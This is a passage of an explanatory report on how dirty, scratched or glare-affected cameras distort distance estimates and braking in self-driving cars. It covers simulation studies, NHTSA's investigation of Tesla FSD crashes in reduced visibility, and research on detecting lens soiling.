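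| Constant error | True distance when the car begins to react | Fixed braking at 6 m/s² | Recalculated braking, up to 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | 56.7 m | Stops 13.3 m short | Stops 2.5 m short |
| 0 | 45.3 m | Stops 2.0 m short | Stops 2.0 m short |
| +1.3% | 44.8 m | Stops 1.4 m short | Stops 2.0 m short |
| +10% | 41.2 m | Hits at 18 km/h | Stops 1.6 m short |
| +36% | 33.3 m | Hits at 39 km/h | Hits at 23 km/h |

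With fixed braking, the 2 m margin absorbs errors up to +4.6%. Recalculation helps because a percentage error shrinks in metres as the car gets closer. An error of +10% is 3 m at a distance of 30 m but only half a metre at 5 m, and the car can still correct by braking harder. At +36%, the car starts braking so late that even 8 m/s² is not enough. On a wet road, where tyres may not manage 8 m/s², the results in the last column would be closer to those in the third.

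These percentages correspond to results from the scratch experiments, where the largest average shift was +1.3% for the 3D detectors with random scratches and about +36% for a depth network with optimised scratches. MonoDepth2's average error on clean daytime images was +9.6%, so a car that relied on it alone and braked as in the third column would hit the stopped vehicle even with a clean lens. Any usable system must therefore correct such errors or keep larger margins than the example.

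The timing of the error matters as much as its size. A car that overestimates distance by 36% begins to react at 33.3 m instead of 45.3 m, 0.6 seconds late. If the error disappears before the car is 43.3 m away, the car still stops in time, however long the error lasted. If it disappears at 40 m, the car collides at 23 km/h with fixed braking, but braking at just under 6.7 m/s² would avoid the collision. An error that lasts only a tenth of a second uses up the whole 2 m margin if it occurs just when the car should begin to react.

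Errors can also begin after the car has started to brake. If the software loses track of the stopped vehicle when the car has slowed to 15 m/s, and releases the brakes for half a second, the car travels an extra 7.5 m and hits it at about 29 km/h. This would resemble AAA's first rainy run, in which the Toyota began braking at its usual distance but still struck the dummy.

### Too far, too near or missing

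Overestimating distance is usually more dangerous than underestimating it, because the car brakes late and can't recover the road it has already covered. After an underestimate, the car brakes early and can ease off when later estimates allow it. In the table, recalculation turns a premature stop 13.3 m away into a normal one.

A missed object is worse still, because there is no estimate to correct and the car continues at full speed. If the detector in the example doesn't detect the stopped vehicle until it is 33.3 m away, the result is the same as with a constant error of +36%. If it detects the vehicle at 30 m, the impact speed with fixed braking is 46 km/h. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports a simulated case in which Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, hit a pedestrian 0.5 seconds after detecting them. In the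 example, half a second would leave no time to brake.

In the random-scratch results, the cars that the 3D detectors lost therefore matter more than the small distance shifts, which would hardly affect the stop. Losing a car for a single frame would probably make no difference, but losing it for 0.6 seconds at the critical distance would be as bad as the largest optimised shift.

The same asymmetry applies to lane changes. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a vehicle overestimates the distance to a neighbouring car seen by a side camera, it may move into that car's path. If it underestimates the distance, it waits longer than it needs to.

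False braking becomes a hazard when somebody is close behind. In a calculated example, a car at 20 m/s brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there. A driver following 20 m behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first before either has stopped, while moving about 32 km/h faster. A phantom obstacle that lasts until the car has stopped on a fast road can therefore cause a serious crash. If the false braking lasts only half a second, the first car loses just 3 m/s and the driver behind has several seconds to adjust, so a brief phantom obstacle is mostly a nuisance.

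One large simulation study separates these kinds of error. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, let a simulated car cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five other vehicles with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h. They ran 8,695 crossings with correct perception and 9,661 with faults. The faults changed the list of vehicles that the control software received, so no camera images or detectors were involved. (As a motivating example, the paper shows an insect on a rear camera that became a giant fly in the car's all-round view.)

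Missed vehicles, blind regions, phantom vehicles, wrong directions and delays of only about 0.29 and 0.58 seconds all significantly increased the odds of a collision. In the braking example, the vehicle travels 5.8 m in 0.29 seconds, nearly three times the margin.

Proportional distance errors reduced the smallest gap between the car and other traffic but did not significantly increase the odds of a collision. The errors ranged from −100% to +100% and stayed constant throughout a run. About half of them made the other vehicles seem nearer, and the same factor applied to every vehicle, which may help explain the result. The car also had to choose a gap in crossing traffic, where it is less clear that overestimating distance is more dangerous than underestimating it. A vehicle that seems nearer than it is also seems likely to clear the crossing sooner, so an underestimate could make the car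 detect a gap that isn't there. The result supports the view that missed objects are more dangerous than distance errors, but it doesn't show that a car approaching a stopped vehicle can tolerate a large overestimate.

### Degraded cameras in driving simulators

Simulators can also feed degraded images to a full driving system. The system's earlier errors then change where the car goes next, an effect that recorded drives can't reproduce.

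Ceccarelli and Secci used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020). Their driving software received one front-camera image of 384 × 160 pixels and the car's speed. It placed five points on the image as the path to follow, and a simple controller turned these into steering, throttle and braking. The software had no lidar or radar and did not produce a list of objects or distances.

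The car drove in a small town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians, in three kinds of weather. Fifty runs followed straight roads, 50 included one turn and 50 followed longer routes. The researchers repeated these 150 runs with each of 17 camera failures, for 2,700 runs in total and about 80 hours of simulated driving. A run failed if the car hit something or took too long.

With clean images, the car had 4 collisions in 150 runs, all on the longer routes. It had 5 with one dead pixel and 6 with faint banding, differences too small to distinguish from the clean result. A black image, strong blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens gave the worst results. The software had been trained on images with added blur and noise, but this did not protect it against stronger blur and noise.

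Most collisions happened in turns. On straight roads the car could generally still avoid the vehicle in front, which fits AAA's results with stamped dirt. This difference suggests that many collisions came from a badly chosen path rather than a wrong distance. Some straight runs succeeded even with a black image because the road happened to be empty. In a few others, the car stopped for a vehicle and never set off again, until the run timed out. These stops can't be distinguished from crashes by the success rate alone.

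The same study ran six detectors on KITTI images with these failures, and some of the results disagree with those of the driving test. Across 16 pictures of scratched lenses, the average precision of the four single-camera 2D detectors fell by only 2 to 6 percentage points on average, although a broken lens was among the worst failures for driving. Removing colour cut the same detectors' scores from about 87% to below 10%, yet it was not among the worst failures for driving. Colour may have mattered less there because the driving software had trained with altered colours. The scratch results may differ because the driving test used only one of the 16 pictures, and the worst picture cut one detector's score from 88% to 60%. A detector's score on damaged images is therefore a weak guide to how other software will drive with them.

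Ceccarelli and Secci left flare out of the driving test because realistic flare would have to change with the sun's position and the car's movement. The study therefore provides no evidence about flare, the case that matters most for scratches.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, criticise this design for testing only a car without lidar and for not checking that the failures caused the accidents. The second complaint seems too strong, since Ceccarelli and Secci repeated the same runs with clean images and found only 4 collisions. But they compared totals and did not check run by run whether a collision disappeared when the camera was clean.

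Tian and colleagues tested how camera faults affect Apollo, a self-driving system that combines cameras and lidar. They defined 16 faults, including mud, dust, raindrops, a broken lens and overexposure, and generated 100 traffic scenarios for each. They counted a scenario only if Apollo drove it safely without the fault. A search program then adjusted the fault's settings to bring Apollo closer to a collision and farther from its original path. They report reproducing more than 60% of the resulting safety violations with a real Apollo car.

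This is good evidence that camera and lidar faults can cause unsafe driving even in a car with both sensors. But it is weak evidence of how often ordinary dirt would do so, because the fault settings came from a search for harmful ones, as did the scratches used by He and colleagues. The violations also include blocking other traffic, running a red light and failing to reach the destination, so a car that stopped safely and stayed there would count as a violation.

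The CARLA simulation in LensAttack is closer to the braking example. Zhou and colleagues drove a Tesla Model 3 towards a stopped fire truck. The car stopped behind the truck when given the correct depth, but braked too late and crashed when an added concave lens made the truck seem farther away.

In the simulation, the researchers changed values in the simulator's own correct depth map, in the area covered by the lens, rather than using a depth network. They chose the Model 3 because Tesla relies on cameras, but the braking software was not Tesla's. They describe one scenario and give no collision counts. The simulation shows that an overestimate can cause a crash if it persists and nothing else corrects it, which also follows from the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that a real lens in front of a real camera would produce that overestimate.

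Newer work mostly uses degraded cameras to test remedies. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulates eight camera faults, including mud, local flare, motion blur and ghost images, on long CARLA routes. Its software estimates which parts of the camera and lidar data are unreliable and gives them less weight. The paper reports better route completion and fewer infractions than with comparison systems. These scores cover the whole drive, so they don't show whether a given failure began with a wrong distance, a missed object or a poor path.

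*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) tested another CARLA driving agent with colour fringes, glare and partly hidden images at a stop sign, in a right turn and on a four-lane road. Its simulated glare whitens the entire frame, so it tests how the agent handles brief blindness. A real streak of glare would usually leave most of the road visible.

### Scoring detectors by the consequences of their errors

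The usual detection scores treat a car placed 1.5 m too far away the same as one placed 1.5 m too near. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a score that separates the two. They call it USC, for "Uncompromising Spatial Constraints", and calculate it for each predicted box that matches a real object:

$$\mathrm{USC} = \mathrm{IoGT} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{3}\min\left(1,\frac{r_i^{\text{true}}}{r_i^{\text{pred}}}\right)\right)^{1/3}$$

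IoGT is the share of the real object's area in the image that the predicted box covers. The second factor compares the distances $r_i$ to three points on the side facing the vehicle: the nearest point and the outermost visible corners on the left and right. It falls below 1 only if the predicted points are too far away. (The paper prints "max" in place of "min", but its description of the score requires "min".)

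If a detector places a car at 21.5 m when it is 20 m away, the box looks about 7% too narrow and too short, and covers about 87% of the car's image. The distance factor is about 0.93, so the score is roughly 0.8. If it places the same car at 18.5 m, the score is 1.

NDS-USC is the average of NDS and USC, with USC first averaged over objects and classes. In an earlier study by the same group, its correlation with the collision rate in simulated driving was 0.925 in absolute value, compared with 0.806 for NDS and 0.699 for mAP. Weighting errors by their consequences therefore seems to predict crashes better, at least in that simulation.

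The new measure changes how some detectors compare. Liao and colleagues tested nine detectors, which used cameras, lidar or both, on nuScenes. Camera detectors came closer to lidar detectors on USC than on the usual position and overlap scores, because USC does not penalise boxes that are too near or too large. BEVFusion and PGD, which also appeared in the scratch experiments, scored well by the usual measures but looked weaker on USC. In separate training runs, the camera detector PETR beat PGD by more than 3 points on NDS, but their NDS-USC scores were almost equal, at 64.1 and 64.2.

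A detector can improve its USC score by placing every box too near or making it too big. A car using that detector might brake for vehicles in the next lane. The NDS half of the combined NDS-USC score limits how much a detector can gain this way but doesn't prevent it, so the combined score is a poor measure of false braking.

Liao and colleagues also changed the training of SparseDrive, a network that plans a path from camera images, to give more weight to covering the near side of each object. The collision rate of its planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while its detection score (NDS) fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5. The plans were checked against recorded nuScenes drives, where other road users can't react and the car's earlier decisions don't affect its later situation, so the 30% reduction in collision rate is weaker evidence than the same reduction in a full driving simulation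 would be.

All these detector comparisons used nuScenes images without added dirt or flare. The measure would also be useful on degraded images. For BEVFusion with soiled cameras, it could show whether the boxes that still matched had moved towards or away from the car.

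## Crash investigations and reports from vehicles in use

Simulations show that a degraded camera could cause a crash. Investigators have to study real crashes to find out whether this happens on public roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) since 2024. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, but the driver must supervise it and be ready to take over. It detects the road ahead using only cameras.

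### How the investigation grew

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged, in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The fatal crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, according to Tom's Guide's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash*. The car in that crash was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

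On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The new notice has the same title as the old one, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The table compares the figures in the two notices.

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
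|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Crashes with injuries | 1 | 2 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| Further incidents to examine | – | 6 |

Press accounts disagree about the injuries. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports two injury crashes besides the fatal one, while Electrek reports one death and one injury. NHTSA's table lists two crashes with injuries but only one injured person. Those figures would be consistent if the agency counted the fatal crash as one of the two, although it doesn't seem to have counted that way in 2024.

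The alleged defect also changed. In 2024, it was a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, but by 2026 it was a failure to detect that the system's performance had degraded and to warn the driver. Under the newer definition, a car that could no longer detect the vehicle ahead but warned its driver in good time might have no defect.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. Tesla asked for more time on eight of them, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. They include requests for the data on individual crashes, the list of software changes and the design of the driver alerts. After a crash in mid-October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the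 investigation as under way.

### Late warnings and lost vehicles

Tesla began replacing cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. At that time it added software, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

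Tesla's answers also revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency does not say how many there were. The finding doesn't cover all nine crashes in the table, since one of those involved a pedestrian.

These failures are cases of target loss, the error that random scratches mostly caused in the simulations by He and colleagues. But they don't show that missed vehicles are more common on the road than wrong distances. An investigator can tell fairly easily that the software had no record of a truck, whereas if it had placed the truck 30% too far away, the crash might look like late braking.

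The timing of the warning matters because the driver is the only backup, and an alert immediately before the crash comes too late for the driver to stop. In the earlier example, a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stopped vehicle. To stop 2 m short of it, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² must get the warning 65 m away, or 3.3 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle. A driver who is looking elsewhere and needs 3 seconds to react must get it 4.8 seconds before.

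In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made the change and whether it studied the effect on safety. The Romanian news article *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* (Playtech) points out that a quieter warning annoys drivers less but is easier to ignore.

In an invented example, visibility is dangerously poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the software recognises 95% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Over 100,000 minutes, the driver gets 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones. Most drivers would soon stop paying attention to them, so a manufacturer has a reason to make the alert milder or harder to trigger. Either change can also make it fail when the driver needs it. The agency has also asked Tesla which changes since April 2023 reduced false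 braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the software miss more real hazards.

### Tesla's update and its position

On 27 June 2024, Tesla submitted its report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023, seven months after it happened. The next day, Tesla began to develop an update to the degradation detection system. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

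NHTSA reports that, according to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if those cars had had it. This is weaker than a claim that it would have prevented them, and Tesla did not expect the update to change the other six. NHTSA is concerned that the updated system also fails to detect poor visibility or warn properly.

In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla also said that a breakthrough called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The agency has asked Tesla for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have it.

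Basic optics gives some reason to doubt "eliminates". Software that works from the sensor's raw measurements may recover faint contrast that ordinary image processing discards. But light scattered in the windshield or lens mixes with light from the road before it reaches the sensor, and measuring the total more precisely does not separate the two. A saturated pixel contains no detail to recover. The method could plausibly help a lot in moderate glare but very little when the sun shines straight into a dirty windshield.

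Tesla generally says that the driver is responsible. The company has repeatedly said that the system cannot drive itself, according to ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*, and a footnote on Tesla's website says that FSD requires active supervision.

Tesla's advertising has been less careful. In its letter, NHTSA quotes 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla says that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and in another, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replies to a complaint about fog, rain and direct sunlight that FSD "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. Tesla's accurate footnote may therefore have done little to protect them.

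### Glare, airborne dust and dirty glass

The investigation groups fog and airborne dust, which are mainly outside the camera, with sun glare, which can cause flare in the camera's optics. The public notices do not break down the nine crashes by cause, so people outside Tesla and the agency cannot tell how many involved effects in the optics.

Neither the notices nor the July letter attributes a crash to a dirty, scratched or hazed lens or windshield. The letter defines reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear", such as airborne obscurants and light sources. It says a car may clear ordinary rain with its wipers and darkness with its headlights, and may handle some light sources by adjusting the camera's exposure. Mud that a wiper can reach would probably fall outside this definition. A film on the inside of the windshield, which wipers can't reach, could arguably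 fall within it, but the letter does not mention one.

In its questions to Tesla, NHTSA comes closest to lens contamination when it asks the company to explain a software change and how it relates to the crashes. Tesla's December 2024 release notes for FSD version 13.2.1 announced the change, which improved camera cleaning and the handling of blocked views. The release notes and NHTSA's question show that both the company and the regulator treat blocked cameras as a practical problem, but they aren't evidence that a blocked camera caused a crash.

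Dirty glass could still have contributed to some of the nine. Dust and scratches make flare worse, so low sun that is harmless through a clean, undamaged windshield can blind a camera behind a dusty or scratched one. A crash report that gives "sun glare" as the condition does not show what state the glass was in. On a dusty road at sunset, dust in the air, dust on the windshield and direct sun could all be present at once.

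Video could help distinguish haze caused by the windshield from haze caused by airborne dust. Haze from the glass should appear whenever the sun shines on the windshield, including earlier in the same drive, where the air was clear. Haze from dust should vary by location and hide distant objects first. The agency has asked for the cars' recordings but not for photographs of the windshields or cameras.

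In October 2026, a Tesla in California drove through a freeway closure marked with cones, flares and emergency lights and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, Digital Trends reports. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or established that anything impaired the cameras. Similar lights made detectors' confidence fluctuate in tests by Feldman and colleagues, but this doesn't explain the crash. The crash came nearly three years after a recall of about 2.03 million Teslas and five years after regulators began investigating collisions with parked emergency vehicles.

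### No crash rate for poor visibility

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is about one per 356,000 cars, but this ratio doesn't measure risk. The 3.2 million include cars whose owners tried FSD once as well as cars whose owners use it every day, and the nine are only the crashes that the agency identified. Measuring risk would require dividing the number of crashes in glare by the distance driven in glare, then comparing that rate with the rate for human drivers on the same roads.

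Tesla publishes distances driven but doesn't break them down by driving conditions. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) summarises the North American figures, in which a major collision is one where an airbag deploys.

| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD engaged | 5.1 to 5.7 million |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.1 million |
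| US average, as estimated by Tesla | 699,000 |

Tesla often uses the last row to claim that FSD has about seven times fewer major collisions. Compared with manually driven Teslas, the figure is 2.4 to 2.7 times fewer. Teslarati reports that independent researchers consider this the fairer comparison, while critics object that the US average mixes different definitions of a crash and different kinds of driving. Even the fairer comparison may overstate FSD's advantage if drivers switch it off when the road or the light is difficult.

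FSD could also have a good overall crash rate and still have a serious problem in glare. If it drove 1% of its miles in strong glare and crashed ten times as often there as elsewhere, its overall crash rate would be only 9% higher than without the problem. If it would otherwise average 5.7 million miles between major collisions, it would average 5.2 million with the problem, and both values are within the range that Tesla reports.

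In its July letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and car model but not by visibility, so the data will not fill this gap. The requested figures also start in July 2024, after the fatal crash.

### Missing reports and missing distances

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes involving FSD, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate inquiry into late crash reports, Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it says it has fixed (NHTSA, 2025).

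Owner complaints do not provide an independent check either, because NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists none as a basis for the engineering analysis. Reports of seven of the nine crashes came from the media or from filings that manufacturers must make under a federal order, and reports of the other two came from Tesla. Crash counts also omit near misses, such as when the car fails to detect a vehicle in glare and the driver brakes just in time.

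Much of the information that does exist is not public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the preliminary evaluation were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) says that one of Tesla's responses has no public version because the company claimed all of it was confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers parts of its data on 22 reported incidents, and the company made a similar request for parts of eight more sets of incident data three months later.

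A federal judge has largely supported this secrecy in a lawsuit by *The Washington Post*, which sought access to Tesla's crash records. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), the judge ruled that crash narratives and hardware and software versions qualify as confidential business information, but was not convinced that the same applies to data on the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. Outsiders therefore can't check the narratives for mentions of the sun or a dirty windshield, or use the software version to tell whether the car had Tesla's update.

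Regulators asked Tesla about the safety of its robotaxis in Texas, including how the cars cope with poor weather. Tesla told them that all its answers were confidential, as Shepardson reported for Reuters.

Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, used redacted federal records to identify three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot or FSD was reportedly engaged. These newer crashes are no easier to interpret, because knowing that a system was engaged doesn't establish whether it caused the crash or whether its cameras had a clear view.

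For depth estimation, the most important missing information is the distance that the software calculated before each crash. In the July letter, Tesla is asked to reconstruct what the car's display would have shown and to draw the planned path with the relevant road users. These images could show whether FSD had put a vehicle in the wrong place, but if FSD never detected the vehicle, there is no distance to recover.

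The letter also includes a question about how well the sensors perform in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The question covers the maximum distances for detecting and for classifying an object, and the accuracy of relative speed, but not the accuracy of distance. Tesla could therefore answer it fully without revealing whether glare makes a car seem nearer or farther away than it is.

### The dispute over cameras alone

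The investigation has revived an argument about whether a car should rely only on cameras. The material Tesla gave NHTSA included a document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the related emails, test records and technical reports.

The title has attracted a lot of attention, but the document is not public. As Playtech points out, the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case, so it does not prove that Tesla regarded removing radar as a mistake.

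Tesla argues that cameras alone are enough because its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, which lets FSD learn to react safely to even very rare situations. It also cites its collision figures and says that photon counting solves the problem of glare. The argument from data is partly right, because networks can learn to cope with defects that appear in their training images, as they did with Chang and Wetzstein's colour fringes. But training cannot restore a vehicle that has disappeared completely into a saturated part of the image. The software can at best rely on the vehicle's earlier position or slow down.

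Musk's view seems to have been more qualified than Tesla's advertising. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage, says that Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. In later private messages, he reportedly accepted that cameras combined with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no satisfactory radar was available. The report argues that this excuse no longer holds because such radar is now common. These second-hand accounts of private discussions deserve some caution.

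Supporters of a second sensor argue that it fails under different conditions than the camera. Playtech explains that radar can measure distance and relative speed when the optical image is poor. The argument is strongest for sun glare and dirty windshields, because radar does not use visible light and its antenna usually sits elsewhere on the car. But radar can also pick up misleading reflections and misidentify objects, so software has to combine its data carefully with the camera's to avoid braking for obstacles that aren't there.

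The experiments described earlier support adding a second sensor. BEVFusion lost much less accuracy to soiled cameras when it also had lidar. But AAA's Toyota kept hitting the dummy when the windshield was wet, although the car's radar was dry, and Tian and colleagues found faults that made a car with both cameras and lidar drive unsafely. A second sensor only helps if the software relies on it when the camera fails, so even a car with radar needs a way to detect when its camera has become unreliable.

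Tesla may have the best evidence on this question, because it has sold similar cars, some that use radar and some that don't. The agency has asked Tesla for its poor-visibility tests from before and after the 2021 change, and for any comparisons between the two configurations. Comparing cars from one manufacturer would avoid many of the differences in drivers, roads and software that make comparisons between brands unreliable, but it would still need to account for software improvements over the same years. Tesla's answer was among the eight postponed to September.

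## Detecting, cleaning and correcting a degraded camera

Before a car can wash a lens, warn its driver or rely on radar instead, its software has to detect that the camera has a problem. Valeo, a large car parts supplier, has published networks that find dirt on the lens. Other researchers have tried to clean the glass, repair the image or train depth networks on damaged images. These groups mostly judged success by how much dirt the software found, how good the image looked or how many objects a 2D detector recognised, and none of these measures guarantees correct distance estimates.

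A sharper image can give worse distance estimates. *Towards Single-Lens Controllable Depth-of-Field Imaging via Depth-Aware Point Spread Functions* (2024) tested the same depth network on clear images and on images with lens aberrations. On one test set, Middlebury, the aberrated images could produce better depth maps than the clear ones. A repair that sharpens the image therefore needs a separate test of distance accuracy.

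### How software finds dirt on a lens

Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019), in *SoilingNet*, formally defined the task and described how a car could use the result. They collected 76,448 images by keeping every tenth frame of short recordings. Annotators drew a rough polygon around each dirty area and marked it as opaque if they could see nothing behind it, or as transparent if the scene looked blurred or distorted but its colours were still visible.

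Software then converts the polygons into labels that match the network's output. For per-pixel output, it assigns a class to every pixel. For per-tile output, it divides the image into a grid and calculates how much of each tile the polygons cover. Per-tile output needs less computing power and works with roughly drawn polygons. Valeo's network reduces computation further by sharing its first layers with the car's object detector.

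If the network finds dirt, the car can spray the lens with warm water and, in some systems, blow it dry. It can also assign lower confidence to detections in the dirty area, or use software to fill in the blurred parts. Less automated cars only alert the driver that the cameras have become less reliable.

SoilingNet detected at least 98.9% of the soiled tiles on each camera, but about 40% of the tiles it flagged on the front camera were false alarms. False alarms can trigger needless washes, which use up water and mean the tank has to be refilled more often.

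A network that gives each tile only its most likely class can also overlook a lot of dirt. Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020), in *TiledSoilingNet*, also from Valeo, describe a tile with scores of 47% clean, 5% transparent, 13% semi-transparent and 35% opaque. It counts as clean, although the three kinds of dirt add up to 53%. Das and colleagues therefore trained their network to estimate the coverage of each class $k$ directly:

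$$c_k=\frac{\text{pixels of class }k\text{ in the tile}}{\text{all pixels in the tile}}$$

The earlier system washed the lens only when it classified most tiles as not clean. On the 4 × 4 grid that Das and colleagues used, mud over the four central tiles would not have triggered a wash, even though distant traffic usually appears there.

In a tile classification test, the network labelled fewer than 1% of the soiled tiles as clean and 9% of the clean tiles as soiled. It was much worse at judging how bad the dirt was. It correctly classified 58% of the tiles with transparent soiling, but only 24% on the left camera, where it called 37% of them opaque. It also often mistook clouds and sun glare for opaque dirt, and washing the lens won't help against glare from a low sun.

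None of this work measures depth. Uřičář and colleagues point out that older vision software worked on small areas of the image, so a car could switch it off in the dirty areas. Neural networks combine information from the whole image, and nobody had studied how they respond to dirt in one part of it. A map of the dirt therefore doesn't show which distance estimates are still reliable.

### Repeated scenes and faulty labels

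Valeo released 5,000 of its soiling images as part of WoodScape, the dataset that also supplied the dirt outlines for the BEVFusion tests. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) found two serious problems with these images.

The images come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames from one camera, and Valeo had put frames from the same run in both the training and test sets. Almost the same patch of mud could therefore appear in both, and a network could score well by memorizing it. Beránek and colleagues split the images again, keeping each run within one set, with 4,503 images for training and 497 for testing.

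The second problem was the labels. In 685 images they were plainly wrong, such as an outline that stops partway across the dirt. In 519 they were ambiguous, and in about 1,375 the annotators had applied the classes inconsistently, calling the same scene transparent in one image and semi-transparent in another. If these groups don't overlap, they make up about half the dataset.

Beránek and colleagues proposed clearer definitions. In a transparent area, colours may change and objects may blur, but lines keep their shape, as behind a little dust. In a semi-transparent area, lines bend or colours become unrecognisable, but objects remain distinguishable, as behind some water drops. Semi-transparent areas seem especially important for distance estimation, because a detector may still find a car there even though its outline is in the wrong place.

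They then trained nine per-pixel networks, which reached accuracies of 91.2% to 94.0%, compared with 87.4% for TiledSoilingNet. They conclude that per-pixel output is better, though they acknowledge that the two studies used different amounts of data. The comparison is even weaker than that, because TiledSoilingNet chooses one class for each sixteenth of an image, which is a different task from labelling a pixel. They took its tiles to be 4 × 4 pixels, but Das and colleagues describe a grid of 4 × 4 tiles per image. The grid must be right, because a 1280 × 800 image would contain 64,000 tiles of 4 × 4 pixels, and the whole Valeo test had only 187,298 tiles.

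When Beránek and colleagues removed the plainly wrong and ambiguous labels from the training images, accuracy hardly changed. The networks may tolerate bad labels, but the test set still had its original labels, so a network that learned to outline dirt more accurately might not have scored higher.

### Why a scratch may go unnoticed

A detector of this kind could easily miss a scratch. Its labels describe mud, water and similar dirt, not streaks of light. A scratched cover also has almost no effect until a bright light reaches it, as He and colleagues found with the SUV's lights off.

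Defects are harder to identify when they move across the image. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, a 2022 thesis, separates static soiling, such as dried mud, from dynamic soiling, such as water and foam. Software can recognise dried mud because it stays in place while the scene moves behind it, but the streak that a scratch produces under a headlight moves with the headlight. If the software waits several seconds for a stable patch before it reports a fault, the streak may be gone. If it mistakes the streak for dirt and washes the lens, the washing won't remove the scratch.

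A fault detector can miss nearly all the faults it wasn't designed to find. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a monitor for surveillance cameras, designed to detect obstructions that wipe out the image's texture and abrupt changes in its brightness. On one public test set, it found 66.7% of the faults of these kinds and 1.6% of the others. It raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of video, but a test that short can't rule out a rate of one every three hours.

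A monitor could detect scratches by looking for streaks that keep the same direction whenever a bright light crosses the same part of the image. This seems feasible because the scratch doesn't move on the glass, but it would need several encounters with headlights first. Similarly, He and colleagues suspect that an effective defence has to inspect the optical path instead of the depth estimates.

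### Washing, blowing and heating

Cleaning has a big advantage over software because removing all the dirt restores the original image and distance estimates. So the important measurements are how much dirt is left and how long the cleaning takes.

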